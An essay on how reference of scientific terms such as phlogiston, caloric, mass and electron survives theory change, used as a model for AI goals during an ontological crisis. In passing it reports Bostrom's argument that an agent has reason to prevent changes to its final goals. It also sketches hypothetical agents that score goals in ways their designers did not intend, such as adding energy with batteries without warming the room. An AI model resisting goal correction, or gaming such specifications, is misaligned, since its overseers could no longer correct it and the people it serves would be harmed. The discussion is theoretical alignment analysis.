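# Reference of scientific terms across theory change as a model for the goals of AI systems

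## Four replaced theories and the goals that could have been stated in them

When scientists replace one theory with another, they usually keep some of the old theory's vocabulary and drop the rest. Chemists no longer speak of phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies gave off. Physicists still speak of mass and electrons, though much of what they now believe about both would have surprised the people who first used the words. Since the early 1960s, philosophers of science have argued over what, if anything, such words stood for before the change, and whether they stand for the same thing afterwards.

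The same question can arise in practice for an artificial agent. Suppose its designers build it to change or protect some X, and describe X in terms of the best theory they have. If the agent then learns a better theory that has no X in it, it is unclear what the agent is aiming at. AI researchers have called this an ontological crisis since 2011. By then, philosophers had spent about half a century on the version that arises when real scientific theories are replaced.

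### Reference, belief and goals

Reference is the relation between a term and its referent, the thing, kind or quantity it picks out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) starts with the simplest case, a name such as "Barack Obama" and the man who bears it. Theoretical terms are a harder case. Scientific theories introduce them for things nobody observes directly, such as electrons, genes or gravitational forces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) also counts a term as theoretical if the axioms of a theory determine its meaning, as Newton's laws of motion do for "force".

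This second criterion affects measurement. Every temperature measurement relies on some physical law; a gas thermometer, for instance, works only if the volume of a gas changes in proportion to its temperature. So an agent whose goal mentions a theoretical quantity has to check its progress with instruments that presuppose a theory, quite possibly the one it will later give up.

*The language of science* (Sankey 2000) separates the question of how scientific words get their meaning from the question of how they relate to reality. The second question is about reference, which is easy to confuse with belief, but people can refer to something they know almost nothing about. Saul Kripke, the American philosopher, pointed out that someone who has only overheard the name "Feynman", and knows at most that Feynman was a physicist, can still refer to him by asking who Feynman is. The phlogiston chemists,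 by contrast, had many detailed beliefs and working recipes, but their central word may not have referred to anything. An agent that learns should change its beliefs about X, but its designers presumably want "X" to keep referring to the same thing.

An ontology is the stock of objects, states and quantities that a theory, or an agent's model of the world, contains. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, and the agent chooses whatever it expects to score highest. The rule can describe outcomes only in the vocabulary of some ontology. This report uses "goal term" for a term in the statement of an agent's goal that refers to something the agent is to produce, protect or change.

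The four cases below range from a word that chemists abandoned to one that physicists never considered abandoning. Each comes with a goal stated in the old theory's terms. The goals are invented examples, and the same four appear throughout.

### Phlogiston

The phlogiston theory goes back to two German chemists, Johann Becher and Georg Stahl, and Stahl coined the word "phlogiston". According to *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames* (Schurz and Votsis, 2014), the theory held that combustible substances contain phlogiston and release it when they burn. It held that metals also release phlogiston when roasted in air, leaving a residue called calx. Phlogiston chemists therefore took a metal to be a compound of calx and phlogiston, and calx to be the simpler substance. Heating the calx with coal, which they thought was rich in phlogiston, gives the metal back. The theory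 made good predictions about reactions of this kind.

Joseph Priestley, an English chemist, applied the phlogiston theory to air. In *Experiments and Observations on Different Kinds of Air*, he argued that burning and breathing load the air with phlogiston until it is unfit for either, and that growing plants, or shaking the air in water, remove the excess. On 1 August 1774 he used a twelve-inch lens to heat the red calx of mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned with an unusually vigorous flame. The following March he put a mouse into two ounce-measures of the gas. He would have expected it to live about a quarter of an hour in common air, but it lasted half an hour. It was chilled and apparently dead when he took it out, but it revived by the fire.

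Priestley had little trust in tests with mice and preferred to mix a sample with "nitrous air" (nitric oxide) and see how much the mixture shrank. By this test, the new gas was between four and five times as good as common air. He reasoned that it could take up so much phlogiston from the nitrous air only because it held so little of its own, so he called it dephlogisticated air.

The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier heard about these experiments from Priestley in Paris in October 1774. Three years later he reversed the explanation in a memoir to the Academy of Science (reprinted with notes in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*). He argued that bodies burn only in this one gas, which he called pure air and later oxygen. As they burn, the gas disappears, and they gain weight in exact proportion to the gas lost. He concluded that the metal is the simple body and the calx is the compound.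 Lavoisier also accused Stahl's followers of circular reasoning, because they said that bodies burn because they contain the matter of fire, but their only evidence that bodies contain it was that they burn.

The weight gain did not settle the matter as fast as textbooks suggest. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Chang (2010) argues that the move to Lavoisier's theory was slower and less unanimous than even many historians have supposed. Only a few chemists resorted to the notorious idea that phlogiston has negative weight. Others granted that a burning body absorbs something from the air but still held that it also gives off phlogiston. In 1784 Henry Cavendish judged that adding dephlogisticated air to a body is equivalent to removing its phlogiston and adding water, and that it would be very difficult to tell the two opinions apart by experiment. An agent that learned its chemistry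 over those years would have dropped phlogiston from its ontology gradually.

Later chemistry kept little of phlogiston theory beyond its way of sorting reactions. Schurz and Votsis hold that phlogiston does not exist, but they match dephlogistication with what chemists now call oxidation, and its inverse with reduction. In oxidation, atoms give up electrons to a bonding partner.

An agent in 1775 could have been given the goal "remove phlogiston from the air", with clear instructions to bring in plants, shake the air with water, and test the result with nitrous air. In modern terms, plants take in carbon dioxide and give off oxygen, water dissolves some carbon dioxide, and the nitrous air test responds to oxygen. An agent that learned this would know exactly what its old procedures did and what its test measured. It would still have to decide whether to add oxygen, extract whatever gas the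 candle left behind, or stop because there was never any phlogiston to remove.

### Caloric

Lavoisier rejected phlogiston but kept a matter of fire. In his theory of combustion, the heat of a flame comes from the oxygen gas, where it had kept the oxygen gaseous. He later named this matter caloric and, as Chang points out, listed it beside light at the top of his table of simple substances, though it was as unobservable as phlogiston. In *Elements of Chemistry*, Lavoisier cautiously defines caloric by what it does, as the very elastic fluid that causes the sensation of warmth. He calls it "this substance, whatever it is", leaving much about its nature open.

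The caloric theory explained why things expand when they warm up. It held that particles of caloric repel one another and are attracted to ordinary matter, so a body that takes in more of them swells. Joseph Black, a Scottish chemist, noticed that melting ice stays at one temperature however much heat goes into it. He proposed that the caloric passes from a sensible form, which a thermometer registers, into a latent form, which it does not. The total of the two stays constant because caloric is a conserved fluid in the theory.

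Nineteenth-century physicists came to explain heat as motion instead of as a fluid. The fluid theory had trouble with friction, because a blunt drill boring into a cannon produces heat for as long as anyone keeps turning it, and a conserved fluid ought to run out. In present-day physics the conserved quantity is energy. "Heat", strictly used, means energy moving from a hotter body to a colder one, and the energy a body holds is called internal energy. Much of the old reasoning survived. In Schurz and Votsis's comparison, the explanation of thermal expansion keeps its form, with kinetic energy in place of caloric and internal pressure in place of the repulsion between caloric particles. Latent heat also survived, and is now understood as the energy that breaks the bonds between molecules when ice melts and is released when the water freezes.

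The example goal here is "keep caloric in the room". Lavoisier himself held that no vessel can retain caloric, so even in 1789 the agent could only have slowed the leak and replaced what was lost. After the change of theory, the agent's old methods, thick walls and a stove, still keep people warm. But heat in the strict modern sense is energy being transferred, so nothing can keep it in a room. The agent could instead try to maintain the air's internal energy or its temperature, but these goals conflict. The air in an ordinary leaky room has almost the same internal energy whether the room is warm or cold, because some air escapes as it warms and the pressure stays equal to the pressure outside. An agent that maintained the air's internal energy rather than its temperature could therefore let the occupants freeze.

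### Mass

Nobody ever announced that mass did not exist. In 1687, Isaac Newton took a body's mass to be its quantity of matter. Multiplying this quantity by the body's acceleration gives the force needed to produce it, and multiplying the same quantity by velocity gives momentum. Mass is also the same for every observer, and when two bodies join, their masses add. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who have formalised classical mechanics class mass as one of its theoretical terms, though a little more hesitantly than force, even though anyone can feel a weight in the hand.

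In Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, no one quantity does all these jobs. A body has a rest mass, m₀, which is the same for every observer. It also has what physicists used to call its relativistic mass, m, which grows with its speed v:

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here c is the speed of light. The relativistic mass m gives momentum when multiplied by velocity, and it adds up when bodies join. Rest masses do not add in general. If two lumps collide and stick together, the result has a greater rest mass than the sum of theirs. At 60 per cent of the speed of light the square root is 0.8, so a body with a rest mass of 2 kilograms has a relativistic mass of 2.5 kilograms. At the speed of an airliner the two quantities differ by less than one part in a trillion. This is why Newton's mechanics worked as well as it did, and why nearly every practical use of the word "mass"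 carried over unchanged. Most physicists today use the word for rest mass alone.

An agent might be given the goal "increase the mass of this body", stated in Newton's terms. If it has spare iron to bolt on, the goal is clear enough, because adding iron raises both the body's rest mass and its relativistic mass. If it has a particle accelerator and no spare iron, the goal is ambiguous, because speeding the body up raises its relativistic mass but not its rest mass. Heating the body raises its rest mass too, since internal energy counts towards it, though a kilogram of iron warmed by a hundred degrees gains only about half a billionth of a gram. Newton would not have recognised either heating the body or speeding it up as adding matter.

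### The electron

In 1897 the British physicist J. J. Thomson used electric and magnetic fields to bend cathode rays, the glowing beams in evacuated glass tubes. He used the bending to calculate the ratio of mass to charge for whatever the rays consisted of. The ratio was roughly a thousandth of that for a hydrogen ion, and it stayed the same when he changed the gas in the tube or the metal of the electrode. He concluded that the rays were streams of tiny charged particles and that all atoms contain them. Thomson called the particles corpuscles, but other physicists soon called them electrons, an older word for a unit of charge.

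Thomson's corpuscle was a very small body with a position and a path. In 1913 Niels Bohr put electrons into orbits of fixed energy around the nucleus that Ernest Rutherford had discovered. The quantum mechanics of the 1920s replaced these orbits with states that give only the probabilities of finding an electron in different places. Beams of electrons produce interference patterns, as waves do, and any two electrons are so alike that exchanging them makes no physical difference. In quantum field theory, electrons are excitations of a single field that fills all of space. The charge and mass carried over, with more precise values, and so did the name, but it is less obvious that the subject matter did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether even Rutherford and Bohr were talking about the same type of entity when they used the word "electron".

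The goal for this case is "keep electrons in this trap", where the trap is an arrangement of electric and magnetic fields that confines charged particles. Most people will first think that nothing has gone wrong, and that an agent that has learned quantum theory should leave the fields switched on. That reaction needs a justification, because almost everything Thomson believed about the inner nature of the particle has been abandoned. The word "in" also needs a threshold, which Thomson had no reason to supply, because a trapped electron usually has some tiny probability of being found outside. If the goal had been to keep *these* electrons in the trap, the agent would also have had to say what distinguishes them from any others that might replace them.

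### What the orthogonality thesis takes for granted

In each of the four cases, the agent needs both the facts of the new science and an account of what its goal term referred to before it can decide what to do next. Different accounts of reference will lead it to act differently.

This bears on the "orthogonality thesis", which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Critics have disputed it on several grounds, including the instability of goals.

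Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where every point is a possible agent. To move along the intelligence axis while holding the goal fixed, we have to be able to say that a more intelligent agent has the same goal as a less intelligent one. But Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and an agent with much more of that skill will very likely have a different ontology. If the less intelligent agent's goal is to remove phlogiston from the air, it is unclear what the more intelligent agent would have to want to have the same goal.

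Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it keeps them, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them, even while it revises its subgoals as it learns. He lists situations in which it might alter its final goals anyway, for instance to win the trust of trading partners. He mentions a change of ontology only in a footnote, where he says the agent might then change how it represents its goal, to transpose the old representation into the new ontology. This presupposes that the new ontology contains something the old representation can be transposed into.

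Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a later article from a website on AI alignment, makes the same assumption and states the thesis in a stronger form. It says that an agent that wants paperclips faces no difficulty beyond working out which policies would lead to many paperclips, and it treats "how many paperclips would result?" as a plain question of fact. It makes exceptions for goals that no one could work out how to pursue, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. "Remove phlogiston from the air" would not have fallen under that exception in 1775. How much phlogiston was left in a jar also seemed a plain question of fact, and a chemist hired to remove it would have known how to begin and could have shown the results with a candle and a mouse.

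## Meaning fixed by the whole theory: Kuhn, Feyerabend and Lewis, 1962–1970

A chemist in 1775 had no sample of phlogiston to show a newcomer, so he had to explain the word through the theory of burning it came from. If a word gets its meaning this way, replacing the theory should affect its meaning. In 1962 two philosophers of science, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, argued that the meaning changes with the theory. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), the American philosopher David Lewis agreed that the theory fixes the meaning and worked out exactly how, but he reached a different result.

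### The argument for incommensurability

"Incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry, where it describes two lengths with no common measure, such as the side and the diagonal of a square. Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, and Feyerabend, in a long essay of the same year, applied the word to successive scientific theories. Incommensurability, in the sense that matters here, is the thesis that the key terms of rival theories lack exact translations into each other. The argument for it runs as follows:

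1. A theoretical term gets its meaning from the principles of the theory that contains it.
2. A new theory contradicts some of the principles of the theory it replaces.
3. Scientists who accept the new theory give up those principles.
4. So if they keep the old term, they now use it with a different meaning.

This stays close to Feyerabend's own summary, which Norton (2010) quotes in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*. The step from meaning to reference depends on the description theory, the view that a term refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. If the description changes, the term may refer to something else, or to nothing.

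Kuhn's best-known example is mass. Textbooks derive Newton's laws from Einstein's by assuming that bodies move much more slowly than light. Kuhn called this derivation spurious. The resulting equations look like Newton's, but their *m* still stands for Einstein's mass, and Kuhn held that the "physical referents" of the two concepts are "by no means identical". Newtonian mass is conserved, whereas Einsteinian mass is convertible with energy. Kuhn insisted that they are not the same quantity even at low speeds, where measurements of the two agree.

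Feyerabend's longest example is temperature. In classical thermodynamics, heat never passes by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. In the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, it occasionally does, though the chance is negligible for anything large enough to see. The kinetic theory therefore has no quantity that strictly obeys the old law, and Feyerabend concluded that the word "temperature" expresses different concepts in the two theories. He argued similarly about mass, which for Newton is a property of the body alone but in relativity depends on how the body moves relative to an observer. That is true of relativistic mass, though not of rest mass.

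Kuhn's and Feyerabend's versions of incommensurability differ in scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* explains that for Feyerabend incommensurability was a logical relation between theories. No prediction deduced from one can agree with or contradict a prediction deduced from the other. He thought that only universal theories, such as Newtonian mechanics, could be related in this way. Kuhn included much smaller changes, and one of his standard cases is the move from Ptolemy's astronomy to Copernicus's, which Feyerabend did not count as a case of incommensurability.

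Kuhn and Feyerabend both denied that incommensurability stops scientists from comparing theories. Feyerabend pointed to Brownian motion, the constant jitter of tiny particles in a fluid. Einstein predicted its statistics from the kinetic theory, while classical thermodynamics could not explain it. An agent could therefore have excellent reasons to accept a new theory and still be unable to translate its goal into that theory's terms. For example, its designers might have told it to increase the mass of a body, using "mass" in Newton's sense. If it kept the word after accepting relativity, then on Kuhn's and Feyerabend's argument it would have a different goal, because "mass" would have changed its meaning.

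### Kuhn's narrower thesis

Scholars disagree about how much Kuhn meant to claim in 1962. Patton's *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again* describes the early thesis as global and says Kuhn did not defend it when critics pressed him. McDowell's *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference* (2025) argues that the thesis was local from the start, because Kuhn's own examples depend on shared words. Lavoisier, for instance, was convinced that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere before he could say which part. He could not have carried the question of which part into the new chemistry if "burning" and "atmosphere" had changed their meanings.

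In its later form, the thesis covers only small groups of kind terms (words for kinds of things, such as "planet" or "metal") that people have to learn together. Kuhn held that two kinds in the same vocabulary cannot overlap unless one includes the other. Nothing is both a dog and a cat, though every dog is an animal. Ptolemy's planets include the sun but not the earth, and Copernicus's include the earth but not the sun. An astronomer cannot add Ptolemy's word to Copernicus's vocabulary, because Mars would then belong to two overlapping kinds that obey different laws, but can still learn Ptolemy's vocabulary separately, as one learns a foreign language. In the same way, an agent might remember phlogiston chemistry perfectly and still be unable to restate "remove phlogiston from the air" in the chemistry it now believes.

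Many philosophers thought that the causal-historical theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, had disposed of incommensurability. According to that theory, a term refers to whatever its first use was causally tied to, regardless of what speakers later believe. Yet Kuhn called the theory "a great advance" and, McDowell explains, accepted it in part. Kuhn thought it came very close to working for "gold", because people applied the word to the same samples before and after chemists learned about atomic numbers. He also thought it could trace individual bodies, such as Mars and the earth, through the Copernican revolution, but not the kind *planet*.

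Kuhn thought "water" was another failure. Chemists in 1750 took being liquid to be essential to water, but ice and steam are also H₂O. Kuhn called this sort of change a redubbing, in which speakers reattach an old word to a partly different set of samples. An agent ordered to keep the water in a tank would have failed when the tank froze if it used the chemistry of 1750, but with modern chemistry it would have lost no water.

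McDowell concludes that Kuhn was not a description theorist. For Kuhn, speakers must share a way of sorting things into kinds, but they need not agree on any definition. If this is right, the causal theory alone does not rule out incommensurability, and someone still has to check whether each term was redubbed.

### Different meanings, one referent

Israel Scheffler gave an early reply in 1967, using Gottlob Frege's distinction between sense and reference. The sense of an expression is the way it presents the thing it refers to. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different senses, but both refer to Venus. So even if the sense of "mass" changed in 1905, physicists may have gone on talking about the same thing. Howard Sankey has made a similar point against Kuhn's later thesis. He argues that if two theories deal with the same domain, their terms will refer to the same things or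 to overlapping sets of things, and their claims can still conflict.

The reply shows that reference can survive a change of meaning. Whether it does in a particular case depends partly on what else the term might refer to. Suppose someone weighs a bag of five-gram coins and reads 51 grams. The bag must hold ten coins, because the number of coins has to be whole. A description that contains errors can still single out one candidate if the candidates are far apart, but if they are as close together as the points on a line, the smallest error leads to a different one. Norton argues that anyone who takes current physics as a guide to reality should think that physical quantities are far apart. Newton's and Einstein's theories give the moon the same mass, up to tiny errors, and nothing else close by could be what either theory is about.

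This is persuasive for the moon, but Norton compares the theories only at speeds far below that of light, where rest mass and relativistic mass are almost equal. The agent with a particle accelerator works outside that range, where the two quantities differ considerably, and it cannot tell from the errors in Newton's description which one to choose.

### Writing the definition out

Lewis set out to show that anyone who has a theory can define its new terms explicitly, using only words that people understood beforehand. The method starts by joining all the theory's claims with "and" to make one long sentence, the postulate. Some of its terms are new. The rest are old, which means only that people already understood them, whether or not they stand for anything observable. With τ₁ … τₙ for the new terms, the postulate is:

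T[τ₁ … τₙ]

The next step is to replace every new term with a variable:

T[x₁ … xₙ]

This is no longer a claim about anything. It is a set of requirements, and any sequence of things that meets them "realises" the theory. The claim that at least one sequence does so is the Ramsey sentence, after the British philosopher F. P. Ramsey:

∃x₁ … xₙ T[x₁ … xₙ]

The Ramsey sentence has exactly the same consequences in the old vocabulary as the full theory, but it contains none of the new terms, so it cannot tell anyone what they refer to. Lewis therefore adds a definition for each. For the first term it is:

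τ₁ = the y₁ such that ∃y₂ … yₙ ∀x₁ … xₙ (T[x₁ … xₙ] ↔ (x₁ = y₁ & … & xₙ = yₙ))

In words, τ₁ names the first member of the only sequence that realises the theory, the second term names the second member, and so on. If no sequence realises the theory, or more than one does, the new terms name nothing.

A very short phlogiston theory would define phlogiston as the one substance that all combustible bodies contain, that leaves them when they burn, and that turns calx into metal by combining with it. No substance fits this definition. Lewis uses the same example and concludes that "phlogiston" names nothing.

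The method blocks the argument for incommensurability because, as Papineau (1996) points out in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, scientists can give up a theory without changing what its terms mean. The definition of "phlogiston" states what phlogiston would have to be, and a chemist can accept it without believing that anything fits. Lavoisier could therefore deny that phlogiston exists while using the word in Priestley's sense. But the description theory does not guarantee that terms whose meanings stay fixed refer to anything.

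When a theory had several realisations, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap let its terms name the members of one of them, without settling which. Lewis preferred to call such a theory false, and saw no reason why scientists should not hope for a single realisation. Kuhn objected that Lewis's method works only for theories that are "uniquely realizable". McDowell thinks that Kuhn misread Lewis, and that Lewis never expected a unique realisation. But Lewis's 1970 paper does require one, though only in the world as it is. Other things might have realised the same theory if the world had been different.

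### Goals that need an exact fit

The postulate joins all the theory's claims with "and", so on a strict reading of the definition, one false claim leaves it without a realisation and the theory's terms name nothing. Caloric was supposed to be a fluid, and no such fluid exists, so "caloric" names nothing and neither a warm room nor a freezing one contains any. An agent that scores outcomes by the amount of caloric in the room therefore scores them all the same and has no reason to keep the stove lit. The agent that had to remove phlogiston from the air also scores all outcomes the same, but it counts every one as a complete success.

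A careful agent would rarely be certain that the old theory was false. Suppose it gives the caloric theory one chance in a thousand. If the theory is false, all the agent's actions score the same, so it will do whatever would be best if the theory were true. Lewis's account explains what the agent would be aiming at, because a term without a referent still has a sense. In any possible world where something uniquely realises the theory, the term names that thing. The agent would go on feeding the stove because of a theory it almost entirely disbelieves, and the occupants would stay warm only because that theory happened to recommend stoves.

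Lewis did not want the rule to be this strict. He thought a theory's terms could name the members of its nearest near-realisation, provided it comes near enough, though he gave no measure of nearness. A near-realisation is a sequence of things that does not realise the theory itself but realises a slightly weaker or slightly corrected version of it.

This allowance for a near fit matters when scientists revise the theory. One option is to define a term by whichever version of the theory is current. The term's meaning then shifts with every revision, and two physicists who disagree slightly about the value of a constant mean different things by the same words. The other option is to keep the original version as the definition. This works only if a near fit is enough, since physicists will regard the original as false after even the smallest correction. Lewis thought either option was defensible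 "at some cost" and did not choose between them.

Under the first option, an agent's goal changes whenever the theory does. The second requires the agent to keep a record of the theory its designers had in mind. Lewis remarks that on this second option the physicist is the expert on electrons, but the historian of physics knows more about the meaning of "electron". An agent with a goal from 1897 would need both kinds of expertise.

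If a term can refer to something that nearly fits its theory, the electron goal survives well. Nothing follows the definite path Thomson imagined, but only one kind of thing comes close to the rest of his description: a light, charged constituent of every atom with the mass-to-charge ratio he measured. Lewis judged that phlogiston theory "comes nowhere near being realized", but it is less clear whether anything fits the theory of caloric closely enough.

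### Caloric as energy and as entropy

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot used the caloric theory to calculate how much work a heat engine can do. In his account, caloric drives the engine as water drives a wheel, by falling from a hot body to a cold one, and none of it is used up. Émile Clapeyron and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, also built on the assumption that heat is conserved (Saslow 2020, *A History of Thermodynamics*).

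Consider a reversible engine, an ideal engine that could run backwards and put everything back as it was. It takes 400 joules of heat from a body at 400 kelvin (a scale that starts at absolute zero), does 100 joules of work, and gives up 300 joules of heat to a body at 300 kelvin. The heat that comes out is less than the heat that went in, so Carnot's assumption fails for heat measured as energy. But if we divide each amount of heat by the temperature at which it passes, we get:

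- taken in: 400 J ÷ 400 K = 1 J/K
- given up: 300 J ÷ 300 K = 1 J/K

This quantity passes through the engine undiminished, as caloric was supposed to. The German physicist Rudolf Clausius found the relation in 1854 and named the quantity entropy in 1865. If "caloric" refers to whatever drives an engine without getting used up, then it refers to entropy.

If the engine is removed and the same 400 joules flow through a metal bar from the hot body to the cold one, the hot body loses 400 joules and the cold body gains 400. But the hot body loses 1 J/K of entropy, while the cold body gains 400 ÷ 300, or about 1.33 J/K, which is a third more. If caloric is whatever the hot body loses and the cold body gains in equal amounts, then caloric is energy. Lervig (1972), in *On the structure of Carnot's theory of heat*, states more generally that Carnot's heat function is conserved, but that its counterpart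 in later thermodynamics, entropy, increases in irreversible processes, while energy is conserved.

The British physicist Hugh Callendar supported the entropy reading in *The Caloric Theory of Heat and Carnot's Principle* (1910). In *Which Physical Quantity Deserves the Name “Quantity of Heat”?*, Herrmann and Pohlig (2021) test four candidates against what we would expect of a quantity of heat: bodies contain it, adding it usually makes them hotter, it flows by itself from hot to cold, and flames and friction produce it. Heat in the strict modern sense fails because no body contains any of it. Two other measures of energy also fit poorly, and entropy clearly fits best.

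Their list describes the everyday idea of heat better than it describes caloric. Caloric theorists held that friction does not create caloric, so entropy wins partly by doing something that caloric was not supposed to do. Internal energy as a whole is not among the four candidates. A comparison closer to the old theory comes out more evenly:

| Claim about caloric | True of internal energy? | True of entropy? |
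|---|---|---|
| Bodies contain it, and the amounts in two bodies add up | Yes | Yes |
| It passes by itself from hot bodies to cold ones | Yes | Yes |
| Melting ice takes it in without getting warmer | Yes | Yes |
| A reversible engine gives up as much of it as it takes in | No | Yes |
| No process creates or destroys it | Yes | No |
| It is a fluid whose particles repel one another | No | No |

In a 1972 paper, Lewis proposed that a term should name the one thing that satisfies most of the theory's claims about it. Here each candidate satisfies four of the six claims, so they tie, and strictly speaking "caloric" again names nothing. The result also depends on how we divide up the claims. If we listed "friction does not create it" and "conduction does not create it" separately, energy would win. Papineau notes that theoretical assumptions are hard to count, and thinks some should weigh more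 than others anyway.

The choice between energy and entropy matters for the agent that has to keep caloric in the room, because most rooms leak. In a perfectly sealed room it would not matter, since warming the air raises both. As the air in a leaky room warms from 0 to 20 °C, about 7 per cent of it escapes, while the entropy of each kilogram that remains rises by only about 1 per cent. The air in the warm room therefore has about 6 per cent less entropy than the air in the cold one. An agent that took caloric to be entropy would put the stove out, and we have already seen that one that took it to be energy could let the occupants freeze.

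The occupants would want the agent to maintain the temperature. But temperature fits caloric's old role worse than energy or entropy does, because a room does not contain an amount of temperature, and the temperatures of two bodies do not sum to the temperature of the pair. The near-fit criterion picks out the quantity that best matches what the designers believed about caloric, but a different quantity might better serve their reason for wanting caloric in the room.

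### When an imprecise definition does harm

Papineau accepts that some of a theory's claims definitely belong to the definition of a term, some definitely do not, and for others nothing settles the matter. He argues that this imprecision is usually harmless. If only one thing satisfies all the definite claims, and it also satisfies all the doubtful ones, then the term refers to that thing whichever of the doubtful claims we include in the definition.

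His example is the atom. The definite requirements might be that atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemical means can separate, that each element has its own species of atom, and that atoms combine in simple whole-number ratios. We might doubt whether having a nucleus is part of the definition, but the things that meet the definite requirements have nuclei, so "atom" refers to them either way.

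Sometimes a discovery shows that a definition was not so harmless. More than one thing may meet the definite requirements, as both rest mass and relativistic mass fit Newton's definition of mass. Hartry Field later argued that Newton's word referred partly to each. Or nothing may meet the definite and doubtful requirements together. Papineau gives caloric as an example, since it is unclear whether caloric had to be a fluid. The examples of the engine and the metal bar suggest that caloric has both problems, because nothing meets all the requirements and different quantities fit depending on which requirement we drop.

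Papineau proposes tightening the definition once the problem is discovered, but he doubts that there is a right way to do it. Physicists once thought, wrongly, that electricity and caloric were both fluids that flow between bodies. They later kept the word "electricity" and dropped "caloric". He suspects that this depended on whether the innovators wanted to present themselves as continuing a tradition or breaking with it. This does not worry him, because the decision is only about how to use words, and physicists can still state every fact they know about heat without speaking of caloric.

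An agent with "caloric" in its goal is worse off. It can also state all the facts about heat in other words, but its goal uses the word "caloric" to assign scores. How the definition is tightened therefore determines whether the agent lights the stove, and the agent can't learn what its designers wanted from physicists' reasons for keeping one word and dropping another.

The trouble can also start before any such discovery. Papineau requires only that a term have a definite referent in the actual world. He grants that an imprecise definition may not settle whether "atom" would apply to particles that were otherwise like atoms but had no internal structure. He thinks it does not help to treat the word as a fixed label for the atoms we have, because nothing settles whether a nucleus is essential to them. He considers this unimportant, since scientists do not need to know what is true of atoms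 in every possible world. But an agent that plans has to score outcomes that do not yet exist, and some may contain things nobody has encountered before. If its goal were to fill a container with atoms, and it learned how to make structureless substitutes, it would need to know whether they counted.

For an agent, imprecision is harmless only as long as its available actions are ranked in the same order under every candidate referent. This is true of energy and entropy in the sealed room, where the agent has only a stove to work with. The more an agent can do, the less likely this is to hold, and an agent that searches for the easiest way to raise its score may well find it among the actions whose ranking differs between candidates. It could add internal energy to the room by carrying in charged batteries, or entropy by opening two bottles of different gases and letting them mix, and neither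 would warm the room.

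## Reference fixed by causal history: Kripke, Putnam and their critics, 1970–1980

The agent with the stove gets into trouble because a description from a false theory determines what its goal term refers to. In lectures given in January 1970 and later published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that most names do not depend on descriptions in this way. Hilary Putnam reached similar conclusions about scientific terms. On their view, people can keep referring to a thing even if most of what they believe about it is false. A designer who expects an agent to revise its beliefs would want its goal terms to work this way.

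### A first use and a chain of later ones

Many people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt proved it instead. On the description theory, these people are talking about Schmidt when they use the name "Gödel". Kripke thinks it obvious that they are talking about Gödel and have a false belief about him.

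Kripke's alternative has two parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls reference fixing and reference borrowing. Someone first attaches the name to a thing by pointing at it or describing it, which Kripke calls a baptism. Other people then learn the name and pass it on. They need not remember who taught them the name or be able to tell its bearer from anyone else, but they must intend to use it for whatever their teacher used it for. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark lacks this intention, although a causal chain leads from the aardvark's name back to the emperor.

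Names of kinds work similarly. In Kripke's deliberately artificial example, the baptiser says that gold is the substance that makes up almost all of the items over there. The "almost all" allows for a little fool's gold in the pile. Whether anything else is gold depends on whether it is the same substance as the sample, and finding out what that substance is may take centuries. When scientists discovered that gold is the element with atomic number 79, they learned something about gold without changing the meaning of the word.

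In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750 nobody could have told the two liquids apart, and a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts about what they called "water". Putnam holds that the first man referred to H₂O and the second to XYZ, because those were the liquids around them. If goal terms work like this, two identical copies of an agent could have different goals because they learned their words in different places, and an engineer could not tell which had which goal by inspecting only their memories. Some recent work on AI systems starts from this idea.

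Putnam also applies the account to earlier speakers. Suppose a piece of metal that is not gold would have passed every test Archimedes had for gold. Archimedes would have called it gold, and Putnam says he would have been wrong. Putnam thinks Archimedes would have come to doubt that the piece was gold if we had shown him that it behaves differently from the other metal he called gold, for instance by separating into two metals when it melts. An agent that Archimedes had told to collect gold should therefore discard the piece once it has learned enough chemistry, because its goal would still be to collect gold even though its tests for gold had changed.

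### Keeping electrons in the trap

The account works best for the electron. Thomson could not point to a sample of his corpuscles, but he could point to their effects, the rays that bent in his tube. If "corpuscle" referred to whatever kind of thing produced those effects, it referred to electrons, and Thomson was wrong to think that they follow definite paths. Putnam remarks that electrons do not exist in quite the way Bohr thought, but that this is very far from saying that they do not exist.

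An agent that still has the goal "keep electrons in this trap" can update it in three steps:

1. It looks up how the term entered the language, and finds Thomson's tube and his measurements.
2. It asks its new theory what was in the tube and bent in that way.
3. It asks whether the trap contains more of the same kind of thing.

According to quantum field theory, the answer to the second question is "excitations of the electron field" and the answer to the third is "yes", so the agent leaves the fields of the trap switched on. None of the steps requires Thomson's theory to be true. If the agent changes its theory again, it can go back to the tube instead of translating from its previous theory, so small translation errors do not build up.

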